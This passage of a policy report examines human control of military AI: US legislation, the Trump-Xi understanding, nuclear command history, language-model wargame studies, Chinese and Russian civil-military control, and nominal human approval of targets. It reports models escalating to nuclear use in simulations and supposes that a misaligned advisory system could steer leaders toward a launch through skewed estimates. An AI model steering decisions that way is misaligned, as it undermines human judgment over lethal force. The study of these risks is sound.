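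The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI. It authorises a command for robotic and autonomous systems, much like Hegseth's. The committee hopes this command will encourage the Pentagon "to adopt the future of warfare", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The draft would also have the department set up a system for using AI agents throughout its work. The Republican majority accepted rules on human judgment that came largely from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Both parties on the committee evidently want the military to use more autonomous weapons with a person able to stop them, and few of these senators seem to regard control as a reason to go without the weapons.

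The draft had not become law by 2 December 2026. On 14 July the Senate failed to get the votes to begin debate. Democrats blocked the bill over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported, so the delay had little to do with AI. The House passed its own version, which included a programme for reporting AI failures, on 22 July. Committee staff then began to negotiate a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The talks were still in their final stage at the start of December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

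If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, start again. Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so the rules on human judgment would probably return. Until some version passes, the main American requirement for human judgment in autonomous weapons remains a Pentagon directive that the defense secretary can rewrite.

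### The Shenzhen understanding

Leaders who fear losing control of escalation also have a reason to want the same restraint from their rivals. On 19 November 2026, Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed to involve humans in any military decision made by "SI", the administration's term for superintelligence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

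The Chinese account is vaguer and does not mention a rule for military operations. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi had already spoken of keeping AI "under human control" at the White House in September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so the Chinese wording does not show that he accepted anything new in Shenzhen.

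Neither government is known to have published a text. Sky News Arabia notes that Bessent gave no details of a written agreement, no definition of a major operation and no way to check compliance. The Czech site Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm every attack or could approve the whole operation. It also notes that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version would cover far more of a war than the 2024 agreement but is much less precise.

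Even on the American account, the understanding would restrain little below the decision to go to war. A president who ordered a campaign and left the choice of targets to software would still have involved a human in launching it. Bessent's wording also rules out autonomy only for "major" actions, and it is unclear whether "SI" includes the targeting software that armies use today or only more capable future systems. Russia, which CSIS considers closest to fielding a drone that works entirely alone, is not known to have joined. President Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi the same day, and the three issued a declaration against nuclear war, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). But Bessent attributed the understanding on military AI only to Trump and Xi.

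## Nuclear command: always able to launch, never by mistake

Nuclear command is the best case for sceptics who doubt that pressure for speed will push humans out of command. A missile from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under 15. If that pressure were enough to make states delegate, they would have given the decision to launch to machines decades ago, but none is known to have done so completely. However, American presidents did give generals advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union built a system that left people only a very small role.

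### Three demands that conflict

Governments want nuclear weapons that always work when their use is properly ordered and are never used otherwise. Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones.

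Most measures that serve one of these demands harm the other. Scott Sagan gives an example in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the 1960s the US Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so it kept an armed bomber circling overhead to report whether the station still existed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as it expected to in a Soviet attack. The Air Force had added the bomber to make retaliation more certain, but the flights also created a new way for a war to start by accident.

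### Locks, second officers and advance permission

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 found German aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with only one American sentry to prevent an unauthorised takeoff. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The locks strengthened civilian control and made unauthorised use harder, but they also meant that a weapon could not be used if the code did not arrive.

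Commanders worried more that a crew ordered to launch might not have the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for this reason the Air Force kept the locks on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, the military installed the locks as ordered but made them mostly ineffective.

A two-person rule requires two people to act together, so that neither can launch alone. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to reach. To use invented figures, suppose each officer has a one in 10,000 chance of trying to launch without an order, and a 5 per cent chance of refusing a genuine one. If they act independently, the rule cuts the risk of an unauthorised launch to one in 100 million, but the chance that a genuine order is not carried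 out almost doubles, to 9.75 per cent. The Air Force reduces this second risk by letting several crews launch the same missiles.

The rule does not apply to the president. Officers must confirm that an order comes from him, but nobody else has to agree with it.

Pre-delegation gives subordinates authority in advance to use a weapon in stated circumstances. It favours "always" over the other two demands. In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain cases when there was no time for a presidential decision. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders had such authority from his administration to Gerald Ford's.

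One of these plans provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, so a Soviet attack might have led the United States to destroy China too. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would let commanders strike back at only one of the two countries and would keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. The United States reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these permissions in 1976, and whether any remain is secret.

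The argument for pre-delegation is that an enemy could otherwise disarm the country by killing one person. The legal line of succession might be too slow, and many of the people on it know little about nuclear plans. Advance permission also costs almost nothing compared with communications that could survive a nuclear war. A president who regains contact can take back control.

The main argument against delegating launch authority is that no lock can stop a commander who must be able to launch without word from Washington. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander would also be able to make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and wanted every commander to understand them the same way. But in 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft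 massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that delegating early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses a declared red line.

The case for pre-delegation was stronger for air-defence missiles with nuclear warheads, which had little time to hit a bomber and would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. Governments accepted automation in point defence for similar reasons. Even so, Eisenhower worried about authorising commanders to set off nuclear explosions that would endanger allies.

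In all these cases, presidents delegated to people. An order written years in advance resembles a computer program, because its author has to foresee when it should apply. But a general who receives it can notice circumstances the author did not anticipate.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

A leader who receives a warning has to judge whether it is real. As with Patriot's alarms, the answer depends on how common real attacks are as well as on the sensor. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. A warning satellite detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, it would report one real attack and about 1,000 false ones, so an alarm is real about once in 1,000 times. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

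In a crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might rise to one in 100. Over 10,000 such days, the same satellite would report 100 real attacks and about ten false ones, so about 91 per cent of its alarms would be real. The satellite's accuracy has not changed, only the estimate of how likely the enemy is to attack, which no sensor can measure.

The case for waiting therefore weakens in a crisis, when mistakes are easiest to make. Forces on alert also produce more activity for sensors to misread. If the false-alarm rate rises tenfold, only half of the alarms in the crisis are real.

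A second sensor helps greatly. Suppose a ground radar detects 99 per cent of real attacks and works independently of the satellite. If the satellite reports missiles in the crisis but the radar finds none when they should be in view, the chance that the attack is real falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. Waiting a few minutes for the radar is therefore very valuable, provided the country can still retaliate afterwards. A state with missile submarines at sea can usually wait, but a state whose missiles are all in known silos may believe it cannot.

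### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian headquarters that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radar stations directly, found that they had detected nothing, and decided within minutes that there was no attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system.

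Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command again indicated incoming missiles, with numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers made no sense, other command posts had different ones, and the sensors had detected no launches. After the same thing happened three days later, engineers traced the false alarms to a faulty 46-cent computer chip that had put the digit 2 into routine messages where the number of missiles should have been zero.

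Robert Gates recounts in his memoirs that one of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, and soon called again to say it involved 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

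The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. The ground radars detected no missiles, although they could not have done so until some minutes later. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

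Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation, so historians dispute how close the incident came to war. The military reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm.

The Soviet case is better evidence for human judgment than the American ones. In 1979 and 1980 the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so a program that compared the two could have found it as fast as the officers did. In 1983 the satellite itself was wrong, and Petrov doubted it because he expected a real first strike to be larger, which the system did not take into account. Designers could have added a rule to discount small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could have started with a small attack.

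These cases are also a biased sample, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and his leaders had acted on it, the resulting nuclear war might have left nobody to record the case.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that American missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation, so in 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. The fullest account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, and from David Hoffman, who interviewed him for *The Dead Hand* (2009).

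In their account, the high command first had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis. The system then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and ground shocks, and checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leadership, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles, whose crews would not have to act.

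Perimeter was thus a form of pre-delegation in which a machine determined when the permission took effect. Yarynich insisted that the officers in the bunker made the final decision, and Hoffman reports that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Other former Soviet officials interviewed by American researchers in the early 1990s disagreed about whether the system could launch without human approval. Yarynich's account is the most detailed, but he could not have known about every later change. A Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still operational, but Russia has not published how it works now. It is also unclear how free the officers were to refuse, since they were presumably under orders to launch once the conditions were met.

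Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against false alarms. He argued that a leader who knows retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on a warning that might be false, so automating part of the response gave the leader more time. It also spared Soviet leaders from giving their generals the standing permission that American commanders had. But the benefit depended on the system working correctly in conditions that nobody could fully test, and on the leader trusting it enough to wait.

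### Promises to keep humans in control

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the US government to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A defence law passed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. The law sets no penalty for breaching this policy, and a new administration can replace the review.

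The Biden-Xi agreement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons is firmer than the Shenzhen understanding because both governments reported it publicly. But it is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some promise of this kind. The other two are Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. "Automatic" may mean only that officers must carry out a plan without waiting for orders, which would be pre-delegation.

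The Senate committee's draft ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon would go further than existing US law. Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft does not include a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June.

Leaders give up little by making these promises, because few would want to let a machine make this decision anyway. The promises are therefore more believable than most that nobody can check, but they are weak evidence of what the same governments would give up in areas where AI offers a larger advantage.

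### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

As far as is known, no government plans to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, but models could soon help prepare the advice that leaders receive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

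On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

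At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The deadline mattered most for GPT-5.2, which used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It went from losing every game against the other models to winning 75 per cent.

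The rules explain part of this. A side gained territory by choosing a more aggressive action than its opponent, and threats to destroy cities had much less effect until either side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that survival depended on striking first. Using nuclear weapons therefore made sense as a way to win the game, whatever a model would recommend to a real president.

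The games also included accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 of them and objects that none made an action milder. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Payne reports this too, but his totals for all-out war include the accidents.

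The 95 per cent figure is also easy to misread because it is a share of games, not decisions. According to the forum post, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 per cent of its actions. A game of average length had about 31 choices. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being nuclear, 96 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear choice. A model that usually avoided nuclear weapons could therefore still have started a nuclear exchange in nearly every game.

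Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about human crises. They suspect that the models escalate because their training data contains a lot about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and private doubts rarely reach the training data. Both points are plausible, but the results are still relevant to AI advice, because a model that learned to escalate from one-sided texts may carry that bias into its recommendations.

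Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a different method and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models standalone multiple-choice questions based on 76 escalation scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers and chose threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. When the researchers added that the crisis endangered the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option, three models chose nuclear threats or use significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

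The two studies tested mostly different models, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to method alone. But Payne's games added an opponent, a score and approaching defeat, which a single question lacks. Neither study had people answer the same questions or play the same games, so neither shows whether the models are more aggressive than human leaders would be.

### AI in warning and advice

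Under a ban on AI launch decisions, software could still judge whether a satellite had detected missiles, estimate the enemy's intentions, and draft the list of responses from which the president chooses. The 2022 review partly covers these uses, because it requires a human in the loop for actions that inform the decision. But an analyst who forwards the software's assessment without time to check it might satisfy that requirement.

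The false-alarm calculation shows how much influence an adviser can have. Suppose the satellite from the earlier example reports an attack, and the president's staff rely on an AI system to estimate how likely an attack was that day, before the alarm. If the system puts the chance at one in 10,000, the alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If it puts the chance at one in 100, the alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. A president with six minutes to decide might wait in the first case and launch in the second. Either way, he would have made the decision himself, and nobody would have broken the ban. A misaligned system could therefore bring about a launch without having the launch codes if leaders relied on its estimates.

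AI could also make warning systems safer. A program that constantly compared every display with the raw sensor data might have ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in seconds. Checking data for contradictions is a much narrower task than recommending a response, and engineers can test it against known faults.

A model's recommendations are harder to trust. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, a model that was asked each escalation question five times gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An adviser who asked such a model only once during an apparent missile attack would not know that it might recommend the opposite a minute later.

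## Party and presidential control of officers in China and Russia

Outsiders uncovered much of what the public knows about how the American military controls its AI. Auditors surveyed the Pentagon's projects, and reporters traced how the school in Minab got onto a target list. China and Russia have no independent courts, legislatures or national newspapers that could investigate their armed forces in this way. If their militaries keep people in command, they will do so mainly because their rulers want them to. Those rulers also fear that their own officers might overthrow them, which American presidents hardly have to worry about.

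### What fear of coups predicts

Talmadge (2016) argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that rulers organise their armies against whatever most immediately threatens their rule. For many rulers this is a coup, because a coup can succeed in hours, while a foreign war usually leaves some time to adapt. A ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, restricts realistic training, discourages officers from sharing information and concentrates even tactical decisions at the top. He may also control important units outside the normal chain of command. These measures tend to make his army worse at fighting other armies.

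Talmadge expects fear of coups to be greatest where political institutions are weak or where rulers and officers have a history of conflict. Personalist regimes, in which one man dominates both the army and the state, are especially vulnerable. Single-party states with strong institutions should be about as safe from coups as stable democracies, so they can let field commanders make more decisions. The main threat to a ruler can also change. Stalin purged his officers in the late 1930s but moved towards practices better suited to war once Germany threatened his rule and the Soviet Union's existence.

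Her article is not about AI, so any prediction about machines is an inference from it. A ruler who fears coups distrusts independent officers, and a machine endangers him only if somebody can turn it against him. He would probably refuse to let a distant general run an autonomous force whose orders he cannot see or cancel. But he may welcome software that sends his orders directly to the weapons, because it has no ambitions and lets him bypass officers who do. Fear of coups should therefore lead him to centralize decisions, but not necessarily to leave them to humans.

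Plotters would also want to capture such software, since it would give them command of the forces connected to it. Rulers have worried about this kind of capture before. Bracken (2019) recounts in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* that when French generals in Algeria rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle in 1961, he ordered the early test of a nuclear bomb in the Sahara so that they could not seize it.

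### The Party's hold on the Chinese army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Most units have both a commander and a political officer, called a commissar in larger units. The commander directs operations, and the political officer oversees loyalty, discipline and personnel. Both belong to a Party committee that makes the major decisions. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, traces the arrangement to the Soviet Red Army and thinks it gives the PLA cohesion but weakens its unity of command.

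This system gives the Party a reason to resist delegating decisions to machines. A weapon that chose its own targets would use force without the approval of the commander, the commissar or the committee. The Party can vet officers and dismiss those whose loyalty it doubts, but it has no comparable way to check why a machine fired.

The PLA already has trouble delegating to people. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future*, find that some PLA researchers want mission command because battlefield data and new technology will overload senior officers. Beijing's preference for political control works against such delegation. In one possible future the paper describes, senior leaders accept mission command but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates, so the PLA makes more use of "skip-echelon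 command", in which a senior commander bypasses the units below him. Software that connects a headquarters directly to distant weapons would make this easier, as it did for the hypothetical corps commander who bypassed his brigades.

Party control leaves room for some initiative. The PLA has tried mission command in special forces and on warships in distant waters, according to Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns*. Chinese military writers still call for front-line commanders to plan for themselves, even though political control has tightened since the purges of 2025 and 2026, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* reports. But these experiments give authority to officers the Party has selected, so they are weak evidence that it would give machines the same authority.

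### What Chinese military authors write about AI

The Central Military Commission's newspaper, PLA Daily, regularly assures readers that people will stay in command. An article on New Year's Eve 2024 described AI as "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The article favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", DT Next reported. This formula allows more delegation than it seems to, because a general could plan a campaign in outline and leave software to choose every target.

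*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports a keyword search of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles. The number that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, mainly because the newspaper wrote about AI more often. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, and the share containing this assurance rose from about 5 per cent to 6 per cent. The usual justification is that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war, and articles cite the battlefield and the chain of command over 20 times as often as Party control.

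PLA Daily publishes nothing without official approval, so the count is evidence of the institution's public position, not of what officers think. Specialist journals give writers somewhat more freedom. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. The writers of these articles complained that they could not explain or predict what AI systems would do, and some doubted that people could fully control them. Many feared that untrustworthy systems would hit civilians or friendly troops, or start or widen a war.

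Chinese writers also worried about data, because China has not fought a war in over four decades and its exercises lack the intensity of combat. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that some military data existed only on paper. These complaints resemble those of American officers and engineers, which suggests that distrust of brittle systems does not depend on a free press. Yet the Chinese writers generally wanted China to develop AI, because they thought the United States was ahead and saw the technology as a chance to catch up.

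PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 articles, and defence industry researchers wrote another 16. Bresnick makes no claim about their influence. Even the PLA authors may not have known about secret programmes, and the sharpest criticism may have been censored or withheld out of caution.

PLA Daily also publishes both confident and doubtful views of AI. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory from 2023. In some, writers warned that unmanned weapons could escape control or that fast operations could outpace political leaders, and called for a human in the loop. In others, they forecast that AI would first advise commanders, then draft their plans, and finally dominate decisions on the battlefield. These views are compatible because the warnings mostly concern present systems and the forecasts concern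 future ones, which suggests that some of the restraint would weaken as the systems improved.

A newer survey, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found less worry about losing control of AI in more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. Much of the writing was about using AI to find and strike targets faster, and about poor data and commanders who did not understand AI, but little was about uncontrolled AI or escalation. Chinese experts may have become less worried, or less willing to express worry. But the difference may also come from the choice of journals, since all 16 in the newer survey had PLA affiliations, while Bresnick's sample included civilian academics.

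### The purges and what researchers infer from them

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Five of the six men Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were then gone. As of August, the commission's only members were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had built his career investigating officers and had never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key posts had a permanent holder.

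The motives for the removals are unconfirmed. The ministry accused the two men of serious violations of discipline and law, while some analysts suspect a quarrel with Xi over the pace of modernisation. Lim infers that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines can make up for them. Nouwens had already suggested in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025) that leaders might turn to AI-enabled command to overcome disloyalty if corruption in the high ranks continued.

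Purchasing records give this idea some support. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, including requests for AI systems to support commanders' decisions. In a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, they argued that Chinese leaders may want such systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wanted to buy but do not establish why, since armies with trusted officers also buy decision aids.

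Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI, but its editors would be unlikely to print such a plan while officers were reading the paper for signs of who would be removed next. A better reason to doubt that the plan would work is Lim's argument that officers who have watched their superiors disappear may report what the leadership wants to hear, and that AI systems using those reports will repeat their errors.

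Suppose a general must choose one of two brigades for a landing. The first honestly reports that 70 per cent of its vehicles work. The second reports 90 per cent, though the true figure is 50. Software that ranks brigades by reported readiness picks the second, while a general who knew both commanders might have picked the first. False reports would affect systems that rely on radar or satellite images much less, so the purges weaken AI that manages an army more than AI that finds targets.

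AI advice may also simply confirm what a leader wants to believe, as advice from frightened officers does. According to the South China Morning Post, a PLA Daily article warned that AI could ignore alternatives and validate choices a commander had already made. However, Lim found no article that traced bad military data to fear of the purges. Chinese authors may not see the connection, or may be afraid to publish it.

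China fits Talmadge's theory only partly. A strong single-party state should have little fear of coups, but Xi has removed his most experienced commanders and left their posts empty. One explanation is that his rule has become more personal than the Party's institutions suggest. Another is that he is mainly fighting corruption, or guarding the Party's authority out of principle, rather than trying to prevent a coup. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a dispute among specialists over whether the PLA's main purpose is to win wars or to protect Party rule. The evidence so far is compatible with Xi wanting AI to strengthen his own control, but no public evidence establishes that he would let it choose targets across a campaign.

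### Russia's generals and Russia's drones

President Vladimir Putin controls Russia's generals through appointments, the security services and rival armed organisations, not through a ruling party with commissars throughout the army. By Talmadge's criteria, his personal rule should make him fear a coup. He had good reason to in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow before turning it back.

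Later events fit the prediction fairly well. General Sergei Surovikin, an able commander with ties to Prigozhin, lost his post that August. General Ivan Popov lost command of an army in July after complaining about his troops' losses, and a court later imprisoned him for fraud. The charge may have been genuine, but other generals had reason to conclude that complaining was risky. In May 2022, unnamed Western officials had claimed that Putin was helping to make decisions that would normally fall to a colonel or brigadier. If true, this was extreme centralisation, but claims from an opponent's officials deserve caution.

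Russian diplomats accept in principle that people should control autonomous weapons, but want each state to decide how. They consider existing law sufficient and oppose a new treaty. In December 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons.

In a typical Russian drone strike in Ukraine, a commander still decides whether to engage. The V2U drone may be an exception, if Ukrainian intelligence is right that it works autonomously. The inference from Talmadge's theory allows for both practices, because a popular general could threaten the Kremlin in a way that a drone hunting for lorries near the front could not. But the V2U is a weak test, because Ukrainian jamming would push Russia towards such a drone even if Putin trusted all his officers. The Soviet Perimeter system fits the theory better, since it was a substitute for trusting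 generals with advance permission to launch nuclear weapons.

### How beliefs about a rival affect restraint

A state's willingness to keep people in command also depends on what it expects its enemy to do. Suppose, using invented scores, that two rivals each get 4 points if both keep people in command and 2 if both delegate to machines. If only one delegates, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but a state that sees a 40 per cent chance of its rival delegating can expect 2.4 points from restraint and 2.6 from delegating, so it delegates. With these scores, restraint is the better choice only if that chance is below one in three.

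Secrecy makes it hard for either side to estimate how likely the other is to take humans out of command, and both can find evidence that alarms them. American planners can read Chinese forecasts that AI will dominate battlefield decisions, while Chinese planners can read the US targeting doctrine's prediction that adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. Assurances in PLA Daily and the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting do little to reduce the suspicion, because outsiders cannot check either.

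A state's beliefs about its rival can also give it reason to keep humans in command. If American officers expect political control to slow Chinese decisions, they have less reason to shorten their own deliberation. A state that thinks its rival has delegated decisions to machines may also keep people in command to prevent two automated forces from triggering attacks on each other. Many of the Chinese authors Bresnick studied feared something similar. This reasoning is more persuasive in a crisis that both sides want to end than in a war already under way.

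Autonomy also creates a risk that rivals will misjudge each other. Larry Wortzel, writing in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024), noted that China promises human control of nuclear weapons while its military authors push for autonomy in conventional combat. The Washington Times quoted him as warning that a rival might misread which decisions people had made. For example, if a Chinese drone ship fired on an American destroyer because of a software error, American leaders might assume that Xi had ordered the attack and retaliate.

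Even accurate knowledge can go out of date. Bracken expects the authority to launch nuclear weapons to shift with tension and with the enemy's preparations, and authority over conventional weapons could shift too. A government might correctly observe in peacetime that its rival's officers approve every shot, then face weapons that fire without approval in the first week of a war because its own mobilisation led the rival to remove that requirement.

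## When a human approves but does not decide

A military could require a person to approve every strike and still lose most of the control that rule was meant to protect. This is the most serious objection to the sceptical reply. Even if commanders, lawyers and politicians insist on human approval and the armed forces comply, software may in effect choose the targets because nobody has the time or information to disagree with it. A person's approval is nominal when the outcome would almost always have been the same without that person.

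Official assurances do not rule this out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." According to Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where the military can use AI in the steps leading to them. Hegseth's statement would be true whether an officer studied a target for a day or approved it after five seconds.

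### How approval becomes a formality

The process starts with software that works well. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to move possible targets by hand through eight or nine systems, and that the Maven software now does this work in one. The old method was slow, but each transfer gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an estimate that twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If that is right, each person is now responsible for about 100 times as many targets.

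Suppose ten reviewers work eight hours each, or 4,800 minutes in total, and the software proposes 2,400 targets. The reviewers then have two minutes per target. If a proper check of recent images and analysts' notes takes 20 minutes, they can properly check only 240 targets, a tenth of the list. The headquarters would need 100 reviewers to check every target properly, and would probably find it easier to shorten the check.

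Rejections then become rare, partly because they can take longer than approvals, whatever the quality of the software. A reviewer can approve a target with a click, but may have to explain a rejection. Say an approval takes one minute and a rejection fifteen, and each reviewer has 480 minutes for 240 targets. Approving everything would take 240 minutes and each rejection adds 14, so she can reject at most 17 targets, or 7 per cent, before her shift ends. If 10 per cent of the targets, or 24, were wrong, she would have to approve seven of them even if she recognised every error.

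A reviewer who has approved 500 targets without hearing of a mistake will expect the next one to be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch. The reviewer's superiors may take a rejection rate of 1 per cent as proof that the software needs fewer reviewers, although inattentive reviewers could produce the same rate as excellent software.

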